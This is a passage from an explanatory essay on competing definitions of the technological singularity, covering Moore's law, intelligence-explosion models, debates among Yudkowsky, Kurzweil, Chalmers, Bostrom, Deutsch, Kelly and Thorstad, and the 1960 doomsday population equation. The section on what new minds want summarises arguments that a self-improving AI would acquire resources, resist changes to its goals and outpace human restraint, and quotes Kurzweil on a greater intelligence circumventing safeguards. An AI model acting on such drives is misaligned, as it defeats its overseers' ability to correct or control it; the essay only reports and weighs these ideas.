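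The strong claims of the three schools conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, means forecasting the actions of minds that the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. It also assumes that those minds will make progress no faster than human engineers did, which contradicts the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky does not dwell on the conflict between the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools, but if the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict that intelligence will surge.

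Absolute unpredictability is the hardest of the strong claims to defend. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play chess at its level. But Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that its programmers could predict that it would win, even though they couldn't predict its moves. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in a foreign city can predict where they will end up without knowing the route. If we know what a mind is trying to achieve, we can predict something about the result, however intelligent the mind is.

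The essay is also a little unfair to Vinge, who had retreated from the strong claim in 1998. Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge coined the word "singularity", but Ulam had put it in print 25 years before Vinge's piece in *Omni*.

Yudkowsky required a school of thought to have separate premises and conclusions, connected by an argument, so he refused to count a definition alone as one. An old Extropian FAQ had defined the singularity as an inflection point, when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it. For example, nobody noticed the inflection point on Modis's first S-curve, which came around 1990.

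Kurzweil's version of the speed definition passes this test because it has premises about how each stage of technology supplies tools for the next, and he derives dates from them. But "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" is as incomplete as the Extropians' formula until someone adds an argument about what such minds would do. To show that speed is secondary, Yudkowsky needed to show that intelligence explains the trend.

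### Moore's law and the engineers behind it

In 2001, the first time they were in the same room, Yudkowsky questioned Kurzweil about one of his charts. It showed $1,000 buying a computer as powerful as a human brain, then one a thousand times as powerful, then one a billion times as powerful, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to continue a trend produced by human engineers past the arrival of minds with a billion times their computing power. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was exactly what would keep the trend going.

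Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was treating Moore's law as the primary phenomenon and superintelligence as a secondary one that would take whatever form fit the curve. He acknowledged that Kurzweil had answered off the cuff and might have revised his answer since.

Kurzweil's published formula has the same feature. In it, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows ten-billionfold between 2023 and 2049, from the equivalent of one human brain to that of all human brains, while the doubling time falls only from 11 months to 8. If machine minds take over the research, an enormous increase in thinking power makes progress less than 40 per cent faster. That could happen if computers became harder to improve at almost the same rate as their designers became more capable, but the formula gives no reason to expect this.

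Yudkowsky worked out the alternative during a blog debate with Hanson in late 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he pointed out that the record of computer chips fits two descriptions equally well. Computing power may double every eighteen months of calendar time, or every eighteen months of work by the engineers. No measurement can distinguish the two while the engineers think at a constant speed.

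Suppose the engineers are uploads who run on the chips they design. If a doubling still takes eighteen months of their own time, the result is the 1996 series with a shorter first step, and it ends after 36 calendar months.

In the post, Yudkowsky states this as an equation. Let s be the speed of computers, t calendar time and y the time that the engineers experience. In suitable units s = e^y, and for human engineers y and t are the same. For uploads, each calendar year contains s years of experienced time, so

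dy/dt = s = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. Speed is then 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches C. With eighteen-month doublings this happens after about 26 months rather than 36, because the engineers speed up continuously in the equation but only after each doubling in the series. In the growth equation given earlier, moving the engineers onto their own chips raises the exponent φ from 1 to 2, the value that produces the hyperbola in the table.

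As in 1998, Yudkowsky meant the loop only as an illustration and did not believe in the infinity. He argued only that a trend recorded under human researchers predicts far too little progress once the researchers themselves speed up. The same reasoning applies to interruptions. If Moore's law would have stalled for ten years with human engineers, engineers who think 64 times as fast would get through the stall in about eight weeks.

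In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky compared this with the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists should model the causes of such a trade-off, because the trade-off itself may not survive a change of policy. Yudkowsky argued that Moore's law might similarly change if the engineers who produced it were replaced.

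As an extreme case, he also considered minds running at a million times human speed. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass for them in about 21 hours. He asked whether such minds would still need a year and a half to produce their next generation of chips.

Yudkowsky assumed that robotics would give the uploads hands and senses that sped up along with their thoughts, but physical work might still take a good part of the original time. If six of the original eighteen months go on making test chips and waiting for results, and faster thinking can't shorten them, the doublings take 18 months, 12, 9, 7.5 and so on, but never less than 6. A fixed delay like this is enough to stop computing power from becoming infinite in a finite time. Growth becomes roughly exponential again, although computing power now almost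 quadruples each year instead of rising by 59 per cent, so Yudkowsky's weaker conclusion still holds in this case.

### Engineers who already had computers

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on the debate, argued that chip engineers already used computers, so the advances described by Moore's law were contributing to further advances long before any machine could replace the engineers. Intel's chips also helped people everywhere write software and design components that Intel then used.

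Yudkowsky proposed testing for strong feedback by changing the engineers' supply of computing power and seeing how much their rate of progress changes. He guessed that Intel would need perhaps nineteen months per doubling instead of eighteen if its engineers had computers from ten years earlier, and seventeen if they had computers from ten years ahead, and he invited anyone from Intel to correct him. By contrast, uploads who received chips six doublings ahead would progress 64 times as fast.

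A former Intel employee who signed himself Jed, and who had run an AI lab in the company's process engineering area, thought that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. The slowest paths in a chip limit its speed, and engineers find and fix them with physically realistic simulations. Jed guessed that with computers from ten years ahead, design cycles would run hundreds of times faster. He assumed no gain in the development of smaller components, much of which depends on physical experiments. Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted he had had "no idea they depended so heavily on actual physics simulations".

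Jed's account undermines the premise that Moore's law describes progress made by researchers whose abilities stayed constant. Their brains stayed the same, but their tools improved enormously. If those tools helped as much as he thought and progress still did not speed up, chip design must have been getting harder fast enough to offset the help.

The figures of Bloom and colleagues imply a φ of about 0.8 for chip density at a fixed level of research effort, which already includes any gains the engineers got from their computers. Suppose that human thought makes up a share h of the effort and speeds up with the chips, so that effort grows as s^h. The exponent becomes 0.8 + h, and growth still becomes infinite in finite time if h is more than a fifth. This calculation is rough and assumes that faster thought can compensate for slow experiments, but it suggests that settling the dispute would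 require measuring how much of the research is still limited by the speed of human thought.

Moore's law may also have been regular because companies planned it that way. Yudkowsky suggested in a footnote that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations. If so, the smooth curve is weak evidence of how hard the improvements were to make, and a company with faster engineers might keep to the same schedule and spend less.

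Hanson objected in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also noted that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that most such loops die out. For example, a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can compile itself and run faster afterwards, but a second pass makes it no faster.

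The gradual growth of machine assistance is a bigger problem for the idea of a sudden takeoff. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the subject, observed that humans have not designed computers on their own for decades. If automation slowly increases machines' share of the work, growth follows a different path than if machines reached the human level and then suddenly took over.

### Thresholds and dates

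In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show that a smooth record may not reveal a threshold ahead. Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The threshold was k = 1, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. As the team pulled out a control rod six inches at a time, the neutron level rose and then flattened at every step. Fermi then had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would not flatten. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

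At that point k was 1.0006. The level took as long as two minutes to double only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who had only the graph would have expected another plateau, but Fermi understood the atoms and had calculated where the threshold was.

Yudkowsky meant this to illustrate a feedback process, not to show that minds behave like uranium. He asked how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes to itself. If the return is too small, its progress dies out. If the return is about enough to sustain growth, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which is roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. If the return is large and quick, there is an intelligence explosion.

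The historical evidence is mixed. Exponentially more computing power has brought a given chess program only linear gains in its rating, which favours the view that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. But Yudkowsky argued that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". Even a perfect record of human evolution would mainly show how hard it is for natural selection to improve a brain, and engineers work differently.

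Past the threshold, an AI would have little reason to wait for new chips. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 per cent an hour. If every gain is reinvested, the second multiplies the stake more than 6,000 times in a year. An AI that can improve its own code every hour should therefore do that first. For this reason Yudkowsky did not want his argument to depend on whether Moore's law continued.

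Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also avoided relying on one trend. They compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, outcomes that several paths can lead to, and noted that people tend to underestimate how likely such outcomes are.

The drawback is that nobody knows where the threshold for an intelligence explosion is. Good's argument starts from a machine that surpasses every human at everything, but according to *New report*, a summary of the 2013 paper, an explosion requires far less. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood intelligence the way Fermi understood uranium, and listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things we probably cannot know.

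Years later he explained the difficulty by separating three factors: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of that knowledge. Kurzweil's charts show only the first. In 1988, Moravec had used a hardware trend to project human-level AI by about 2010, but it had not been built by then, even though the hardware was available.

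Yudkowsky himself gave the defenders of trends their best reply, through an imaginary critic in the 2013 paper. The critic objects that everyone can see chips getting faster, but nobody can see or measure "difficulty" or "knowledge", and other hidden curves might give entirely different answers. Hanson likewise thought it "way too easy" to invent new abstractions, and wanted people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future.

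Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, an estimate based on how similar cases turned out. For example, people predict the date they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail. Yudkowsky accepted this for shopping, because one Christmas is much like another. But everyone chose a different set of similar cases for the singularity. Kurzweil used Moore's law, Hanson used transitions such as farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion used beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have "a 0% success rate".

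The critic is right that predicting a date requires a trend. Vinge's definition contains no trend, so he had to use one from hardware to arrive at 2005 to 2030, and Yudkowsky stopped predicting dates when he stopped relying on trends. But a trend supports a date only while its causes stay in place. Kurzweil could reasonably use his curve to estimate when hardware would match a brain, but to predict what would happen once such machines were doing the research, he also needed a theory of how research depends on the researcher.

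### What the new minds want

A chart of computing power also leaves out goals, which mattered more and more to Yudkowsky. The 2013 paper summarises his position in four theses. The first is that an AI that improves itself may grow in capability quickly by human standards. The second is that a mind can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The third is that human values are too complex to reduce to a simple instruction such as making people happy. The fourth is that, whatever its final goal, an AI will usually try to acquire matter and energy, and will avoid changes to its own code that would alter its goals.

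If all four are true, the future depends heavily on what the first strongly self-improving AI wants. Yudkowsky thought it possible in principle, though difficult, to give such an AI good goals and keep them stable while it rewrites itself. He therefore regarded a powerful intelligence explosion as neither good nor bad in itself. It would make the design of the AI matter more. (He and Nate Soares turned a much more pessimistic version of the argument into a book in 2025.)

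Yudkowsky's argument also depends on speed. His first thesis is about how long the growth takes compared with human experience, from which he infers that people probably cannot rely on reacting to an AI or restraining it. If the same growth took a century, people could notice that an AI had bad goals and would have many chances to respond before it surpassed them. Speed may be a consequence of intelligence, but it is also a large part of why the first such mind's goals would be decisive. His argument does not depend on technology accelerating beforehand.

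Kurzweil also considered superhuman minds and their dangers. He expected such minds to carry the acceleration beyond the limits of the brain, and a commenter on *FAI FAQ draft* rightly called his singularity a hybrid of the three schools. In *The Singularity Is Near* he warned that no purely technical strategy would protect people from a hostile strong AI, because a greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent" the measures of a lesser one. Bill Hibbard quoted the passage in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* and replied that designers could build the greater intelligence so that it did not want to circumvent those measures. Hibbard was closer to Yudkowsky on that point. The objection from intelligence therefore applies to Kurzweil's curves and dates, but much less to his overall account.

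### The institute gives up the word

By the time Yudkowsky published the 2013 paper, his side had lost the argument over what the public meant by "singularity". Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University, which taught entrepreneurs and executives about fast-moving technologies. In December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, along with the institute's brand and web domain. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, said that the meaning of the word had "broadened" since 2000.

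The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It found in market research that a general name was better, because researchers could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan". The new name also suited its shift towards technical research.

In the comments collected in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one person reported that nearly everyone who did not know the two organisations well confused them, including almost every journalist. Another said that people in the pub who had heard the word "singularity" answered "ah, Kurzweil!"

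*The Singularity Wars*, an account from someone close to the institute, complained that Singularity University had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, because it mostly dealt with the next generation of gadgets. A commenter thought the university would surely dispute this, since it helped people contribute to accelerating change or at least benefit from it. The account concluded that it was time to stop using the word "singularity".

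Yudkowsky reached much the same conclusion. He noted in the 2013 paper that people now often used "singularity" for a general economic or technological speedup, and he used Good's term, "intelligence explosion", for his own thesis. On his website he wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law, and advised readers to "forget the word".

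## Whether superintelligence would differ in kind from faster human thought

Yudkowsky's objection to the speed definition depends on a more intelligent mind being more than a faster one. If machines could differ from us only in how fast they think, the definition would miss very little. Vinge tried to show the difference with his example of a speeded-up dog, but the example shows only that humans have something dogs lack. Since 2010, philosophers and computer scientists have looked more closely at whether any mind could exceed ours in the way ours exceeds a dog's.

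### Chalmers's two explosions

Chalmers found three senses of "singularity" in use. A loose one is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one is a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. The third, which he took to be the core sense, is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without an explosion in speed.

Speed still matters a great deal to anyone watching. If each generation of the machines described earlier is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and each takes a steady two years, a hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 98 years, and people might live through it without finding any single year remarkable. If each generation also works twice as fast as the one before, the same gain takes less than four years and would look like an explosion.

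Chalmers argued for superintelligence from three premises:

- People will build AI, which he defines as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, his term for superintelligence.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He added the condition that no disaster, decision to stop, or other obstacle prevents people or machines from using their abilities. He thought the most likely obstacle was lack of will or deliberate prevention.

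He offered two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much sooner.

The second premise requires an "extendible" method of building AI, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because people can improve the learning algorithm. Brain emulation does not, because making an emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. Faster hardware would make the emulated person think faster without making them more intelligent in Chalmers's sense. Emulation could therefore bring a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion, unless emulated researchers discovered an extendible method.

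The third premise depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He offers little evidence for it. He noted that the difference between Alan Turing and an average human was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. The example also concerns talent for design, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

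Even if the thesis is true, it implies only a sequence of better machines, not how soon they would arrive. Although Chalmers left speed out of the definition, he needed it to show that superintelligence would come soon after AI+, so he added that such machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain. He also argued that if gains in intelligence did diminish, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

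### Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because it had acquired too many senses and utopian associations. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, even if it is no better or faster at the work they can do.

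The guide compares ways of increasing intelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The advantages differ from task to task. Someone who thinks and types ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do best when they can divide the work, and they lose time to communication. The guide therefore suggests that a fast enough single mind could do anything a comparable group can. A group might still do better at work that needs varied knowledge and approaches, though a single mind could also vary its approach over time.

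Collective superintelligence may thus be largely a substitute for speed, but quality superintelligence is harder to reduce to speed. Bostrom supported the idea of quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals, and humans who have certain cognitive abilities with humans who lack them. Even quality superintelligence requires some speed. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo based on Bostrom's book, defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent.

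Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. Very fast researchers of human ability might design a better kind of mind, and a better mind might design faster hardware. The forms differ in what they can do directly (their "direct reach"), but if he is right, they can all eventually achieve the same things (their "indirect reach").

If a speed superintelligence could design a quality superintelligence within a few days, without waiting for slow experiments, the difference between them would matter much less in practice, and few people would care which came first.

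But the three forms have the same indirect reach only if minds of human ability can design better minds, given enough time. The speeded-up dog could not, so its indirect reach remains that of a dog. Bostrom's classification does not show that humans are already above the threshold of intelligence needed to do so.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, argues that humans have crossed the only threshold there is. He starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical process "provided it is given enough time and memory", as he writes in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website. The brain is a general-purpose computer too, so only speed and memory limit the programs it can run. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he adds that people can overcome both limits,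 because anyone who builds a computer faster than the brain can use the same technology to speed up human thought.

There might still be ideas that no human could understand. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch responds in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. He argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers will provide it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no such aid could provide, then part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers as arbitrary as an appeal to the supernatural.

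If Deutsch is right, we can't infer much about ourselves from the dog, because dogs are below the threshold and we are above it. A superintelligence would be a mind like ours with more speed and memory, so the speed definition would not leave out any deeper difference. His argument is therefore the most direct defense of that definition against Yudkowsky's objection.

A question in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, another page from the reading group, is whether a quality superintelligence would be anything more than a radically faster human, since humans can carry out any computation by following its steps very slowly. Deutsch starts from the same premise. In principle it may not be anything more. But a person doing one operation a second would need more than three million years to do what the 2025 graphics card does in one second. A difference in speed that large determines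 what a mind can ever do, and Bostrom defined quality by what humans cannot do in practice.

One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book raised a similar objection, pointing out that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, so limited memory restricts which theories a mind can entertain. Another replied that we can create more memory whenever we need it. That is true of records on paper, but less clearly true of how much a person can hold in mind at once.

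Following a computation is also different from understanding it. One participant noted that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, without understanding the result. Another replied that Deutsch does not equate computing with explaining. But then the universality of computation does not show that humans can explain everything, and that claim depends on Deutsch's reply to Rees.

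That reply is weaker than it looks, because something can be beyond one mind's understanding but not another's without being supernatural. Another participant said he could not explain to his kindergarten self what group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) implies for semiconductor physics, though the child could grow up to understand it. Deutsch could answer that adults can grow too, by adding hardware to their brains. But then the claim is only that humans could understand what a superintelligence understands once they had extended their minds to match it.

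Patel objected that humans differ too much from one another for Deutsch's theory to be true. He cited a literacy survey in which between a fifth and a quarter of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that such people, unless they have brain damage, differ from physicists in their "software", meaning their knowledge, interests and culture. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel found it hard to believe that so many people would choose to do badly at both tests and work, and pointed to the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch said that some factor nobody had measured might explain the similarity.

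Neither of them could settle what causes the differences, but Deutsch's answer creates a problem for the view that superintelligence is only faster thought. If software can account for the gap between a quantum physicist and someone who cannot fill in a bank form, a machine with better software might be as far ahead of the physicist as the physicist is of that person. People take years to acquire such software, while a computer can copy a program in minutes. The physicist might catch up in principle, but by then the machine would probably have improved further.

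### Szabo and Kelly on general intelligence

Deutsch thinks humans and machines would share a single general ability. The computer scientist Nick Szabo doubts that such an ability exists. He notes that machines have taken over human thinking one piece at a time, first arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each of these grew exponentially for a while, but intelligence in general did not. In the early twentieth century, people saw mental arithmetic as a mark of intelligence, and now hardly anyone notices that machines do it. Szabo expects specialisation to continue for the same reason that modern economies are specialised. Even if someone built a general intelligence, he argues, specialised machines would outcompete it in the market.

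In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, Kelly argued more broadly that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on one scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do. Every design also involves trade-offs, so no mind can be the best at everything. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

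If Kelly is right, the intelligence definition fails because there is no fact about when a machine becomes more intelligent than a human. The speed definition would still work because it does not require ranking minds. Kelly expects accelerating technology to produce a great variety of minds that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

Some minds can be ranked even if intelligence has many dimensions. A machine that was better than every human at every kind of thinking would be more intelligent however one weighted them, and this is how Good defined his ultraintelligent machine. Kelly doubts that anyone will build one, noting that no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. His doubt is a prediction about engineering and does not make the concept meaningless. He and Szabo also expected machines to be less general than they have since become. The same language model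 can now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, although a specialised chess program still beats it at chess.

Chalmers had already restated his argument so that it did not rely on general intelligence. This version requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create programs that are better programmers still. It also requires that a large enough gain in that capacity always brings some gain in another that we care about, such as scientific reasoning. A machine could be very bad at finding acorns and still start such a process. Chalmers left open which capacities would rise together, though he thought the link more plausible for science than for happiness. A singularity could then be defined as the creation of machines better than humans at designing machines, and Kelly's objection would lose most of its force.

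In *The Technium*, Kelly makes a more damaging argument against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind could learn how cells age by reading the literature and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, and experiments on living cells take time. By contrast, Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. Thorstad gives a calculation that supports Kelly. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

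Experiments also offer a way to tell a better mind from a faster one. Suppose a problem takes a hundred experiments, each lasting a month and depending on the one before. A researcher who thinks a million times faster than a human still needs more than eight years. A better researcher who chooses experiments well enough to need only ten finishes in ten months. But the fast researcher has the equivalent of about 83,000 years of thinking time between results and might use it to choose just as well, in which case the two are the same for practical purposes. Otherwise, quality is a difference in its own right, and we could measure it by the number of experiments saved.

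### Felten and the scale of chess ratings

In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten argued that machine intelligence might improve without an intelligence explosion. He plotted the playing strength of the best chess programs, as measured by their Elo ratings. The ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, even though computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially.

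Felten suggested that designing machines might be like chess, with a machine's skill as a designer rising only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If that skill determines how much intelligence grows each year, intelligence at time T is roughly proportional to T × log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this very plausible, though he did not claim to know it, and he thought the burden of proof was on people who predict an explosion.

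The straight line depends partly on how Elo ratings work. A player rated 100 points above another should score about 64 per cent against them, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, so a lead of 1,000 points means odds of about 300 to 1. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Chalmers had acknowledged more generally that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly another, perhaps its logarithm, on which it does not. He therefore limited his argument to measures that roughly match our intuitive idea of intelligence.

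Felten's formula also assumes that designers of a given skill add a fixed amount each year. If they add a fixed percentage instead, the same logarithmic skill produces a double exponential, by the growth law Moravec considered. The record of computer chips lies between these cases. With the φ of about 0.8 estimated earlier, computing power would grow somewhat faster than the fifth power of time. Whether there is an explosion thus depends on how hard machines are to improve, which chess ratings don't measure.

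However, changing the scale never changes the ranking. Deep Blue beat the world champion on any measure of chess skill, and the progress that got it there followed Felten's straight line. In an exchange quoted in The Technium, Kurzweil similarly told Kelly that each extra level of machine intelligence takes exponentially more computing power and complexity, so the levels increase linearly, but he kept to his date of 2029. Felten's argument therefore does not undermine the intelligence definition. It is more of a problem for definitions based on how fast intelligence grows, because whether the growth counts as explosive depends on the scale.

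### Thorstad on sustained growth

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He rejects what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He called the growth this requires "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version.

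He gives five reasons. The claim that such growth will happen is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Energy, money and the laws of physics limit growth. And intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power.

Ideas become harder to find in many fields. In drug development, which Naam also cited, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. A physicist in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* described the same trend in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple, but within years a publishable result could require a stack of several perfect layers with wires in exact positions. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines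 would not help much, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

The burden of proof depends on how much growth one predicts. To become a hundred times as intelligent in thirty years, machines would have to improve by about 17 per cent a year, which is within the decades Chalmers allows and far from hyperbolic growth. Growth is much faster in Bostrom's example, where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

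In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement is "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If a machine's contribution to the effort is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom assumed instead that recalcitrance halves with each doubling of intelligence. This makes φ equal to 2 once the machine supplies most of the effort. He cited Moore's law in support, because computer capacity had doubled at regular intervals with roughly constant effort.

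Thorstad points out that chip research effort rose eighteenfold, a figure he takes from Bloom and colleagues, and infers that recalcitrance has been rising. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, and a doubling today adds far more units than one in 1971. At one doubling every two years, chip density rose about three-millionfold from 1971 to 2014, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000. In Bostrom's model, the chip record lowers φ only from 2 to about 1.8, which delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

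Thorstad's argument is stronger when he distinguishes hardware from intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponentially more computing power brought roughly linear improvement. If a machine's ability to design other machines rises equally slowly, self-improvement will not produce the explosion Bostrom describes.

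Thorstad's case gives reasons to doubt both very rapid change and machines far beyond us, which weakens the forecasts attached to both definitions. It does not rule out a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human, and he grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. A singularity under the intelligence definition could therefore happen without very rapid change or machines far beyond us.

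Slow improvement in quality doesn't limit speed or numbers in the same way. A thousand times as much computing power might make a single program only slightly better, but it could also run a thousand copies of the old program, or run one copy much faster where the work allows. If machines could do research at the human level, more hardware would bring more research even if no machine became more intelligent, though diminishing returns and slow experiments would still limit what they discovered. If Thorstad is right about quality, any explosion would have to come mainly from speed and numbers, which are secondary under the intelligence definition.

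## Population and economic growth as the measure of a singularity

An explosion ought to show up in how much the world produces, whether it came from better minds, faster minds or more of them. This gives the speed definition a practical advantage, because statisticians already count people and add up the value of what they make, while there is no agreed scale for intelligence beyond the human level. If a singularity is a very large rise in growth, people can say in advance what would count as one and check afterwards whether it happened.

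In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois wrote in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted a curve in which N is the number of people and t is the year:

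N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lie within about 7 per cent of the curve. Late in 2026 the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite.

This is very nearly the simple hyperbola. In the growth equation given earlier, the feedback exponent φ comes to about 2.01, and the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. Each doubling uses up half the remaining time, so a doubling that starts in 1960 takes 34 years and one that starts in 2016 takes about five and a half. (The paper puts the fraction at 0.445 instead of a half, which does not follow from its own exponent. It would give the 30 years that Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports for 1960.)

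"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives a reason to expect such a curve. In most species, a denser population means more competition for food and easier hunting for predators, so growth slows as numbers rise. Humans, however, can talk to one another and form coalitions, so the paper treats humanity as a single player in a game against nature, one that becomes more capable as it gains members. Its model therefore makes the growth rate rise with the population.

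The formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They also calculated, half in jest, that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate the formula requires |
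|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

For three decades the forecast looked good. The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was ahead of schedule. But the world's growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, well above what the formula required at the time, and then fallen. The early surplus kept the population above the curve until about 1993, by which time actual growth was about half the required rate. Anyone who compared the growth rates could have seen the forecast failing in the late 1970s. A quantity can stay near its predicted level for years after the process behind it has changed, which matters to anyone who defines a singularity by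 a rate.

### Why the curve broke

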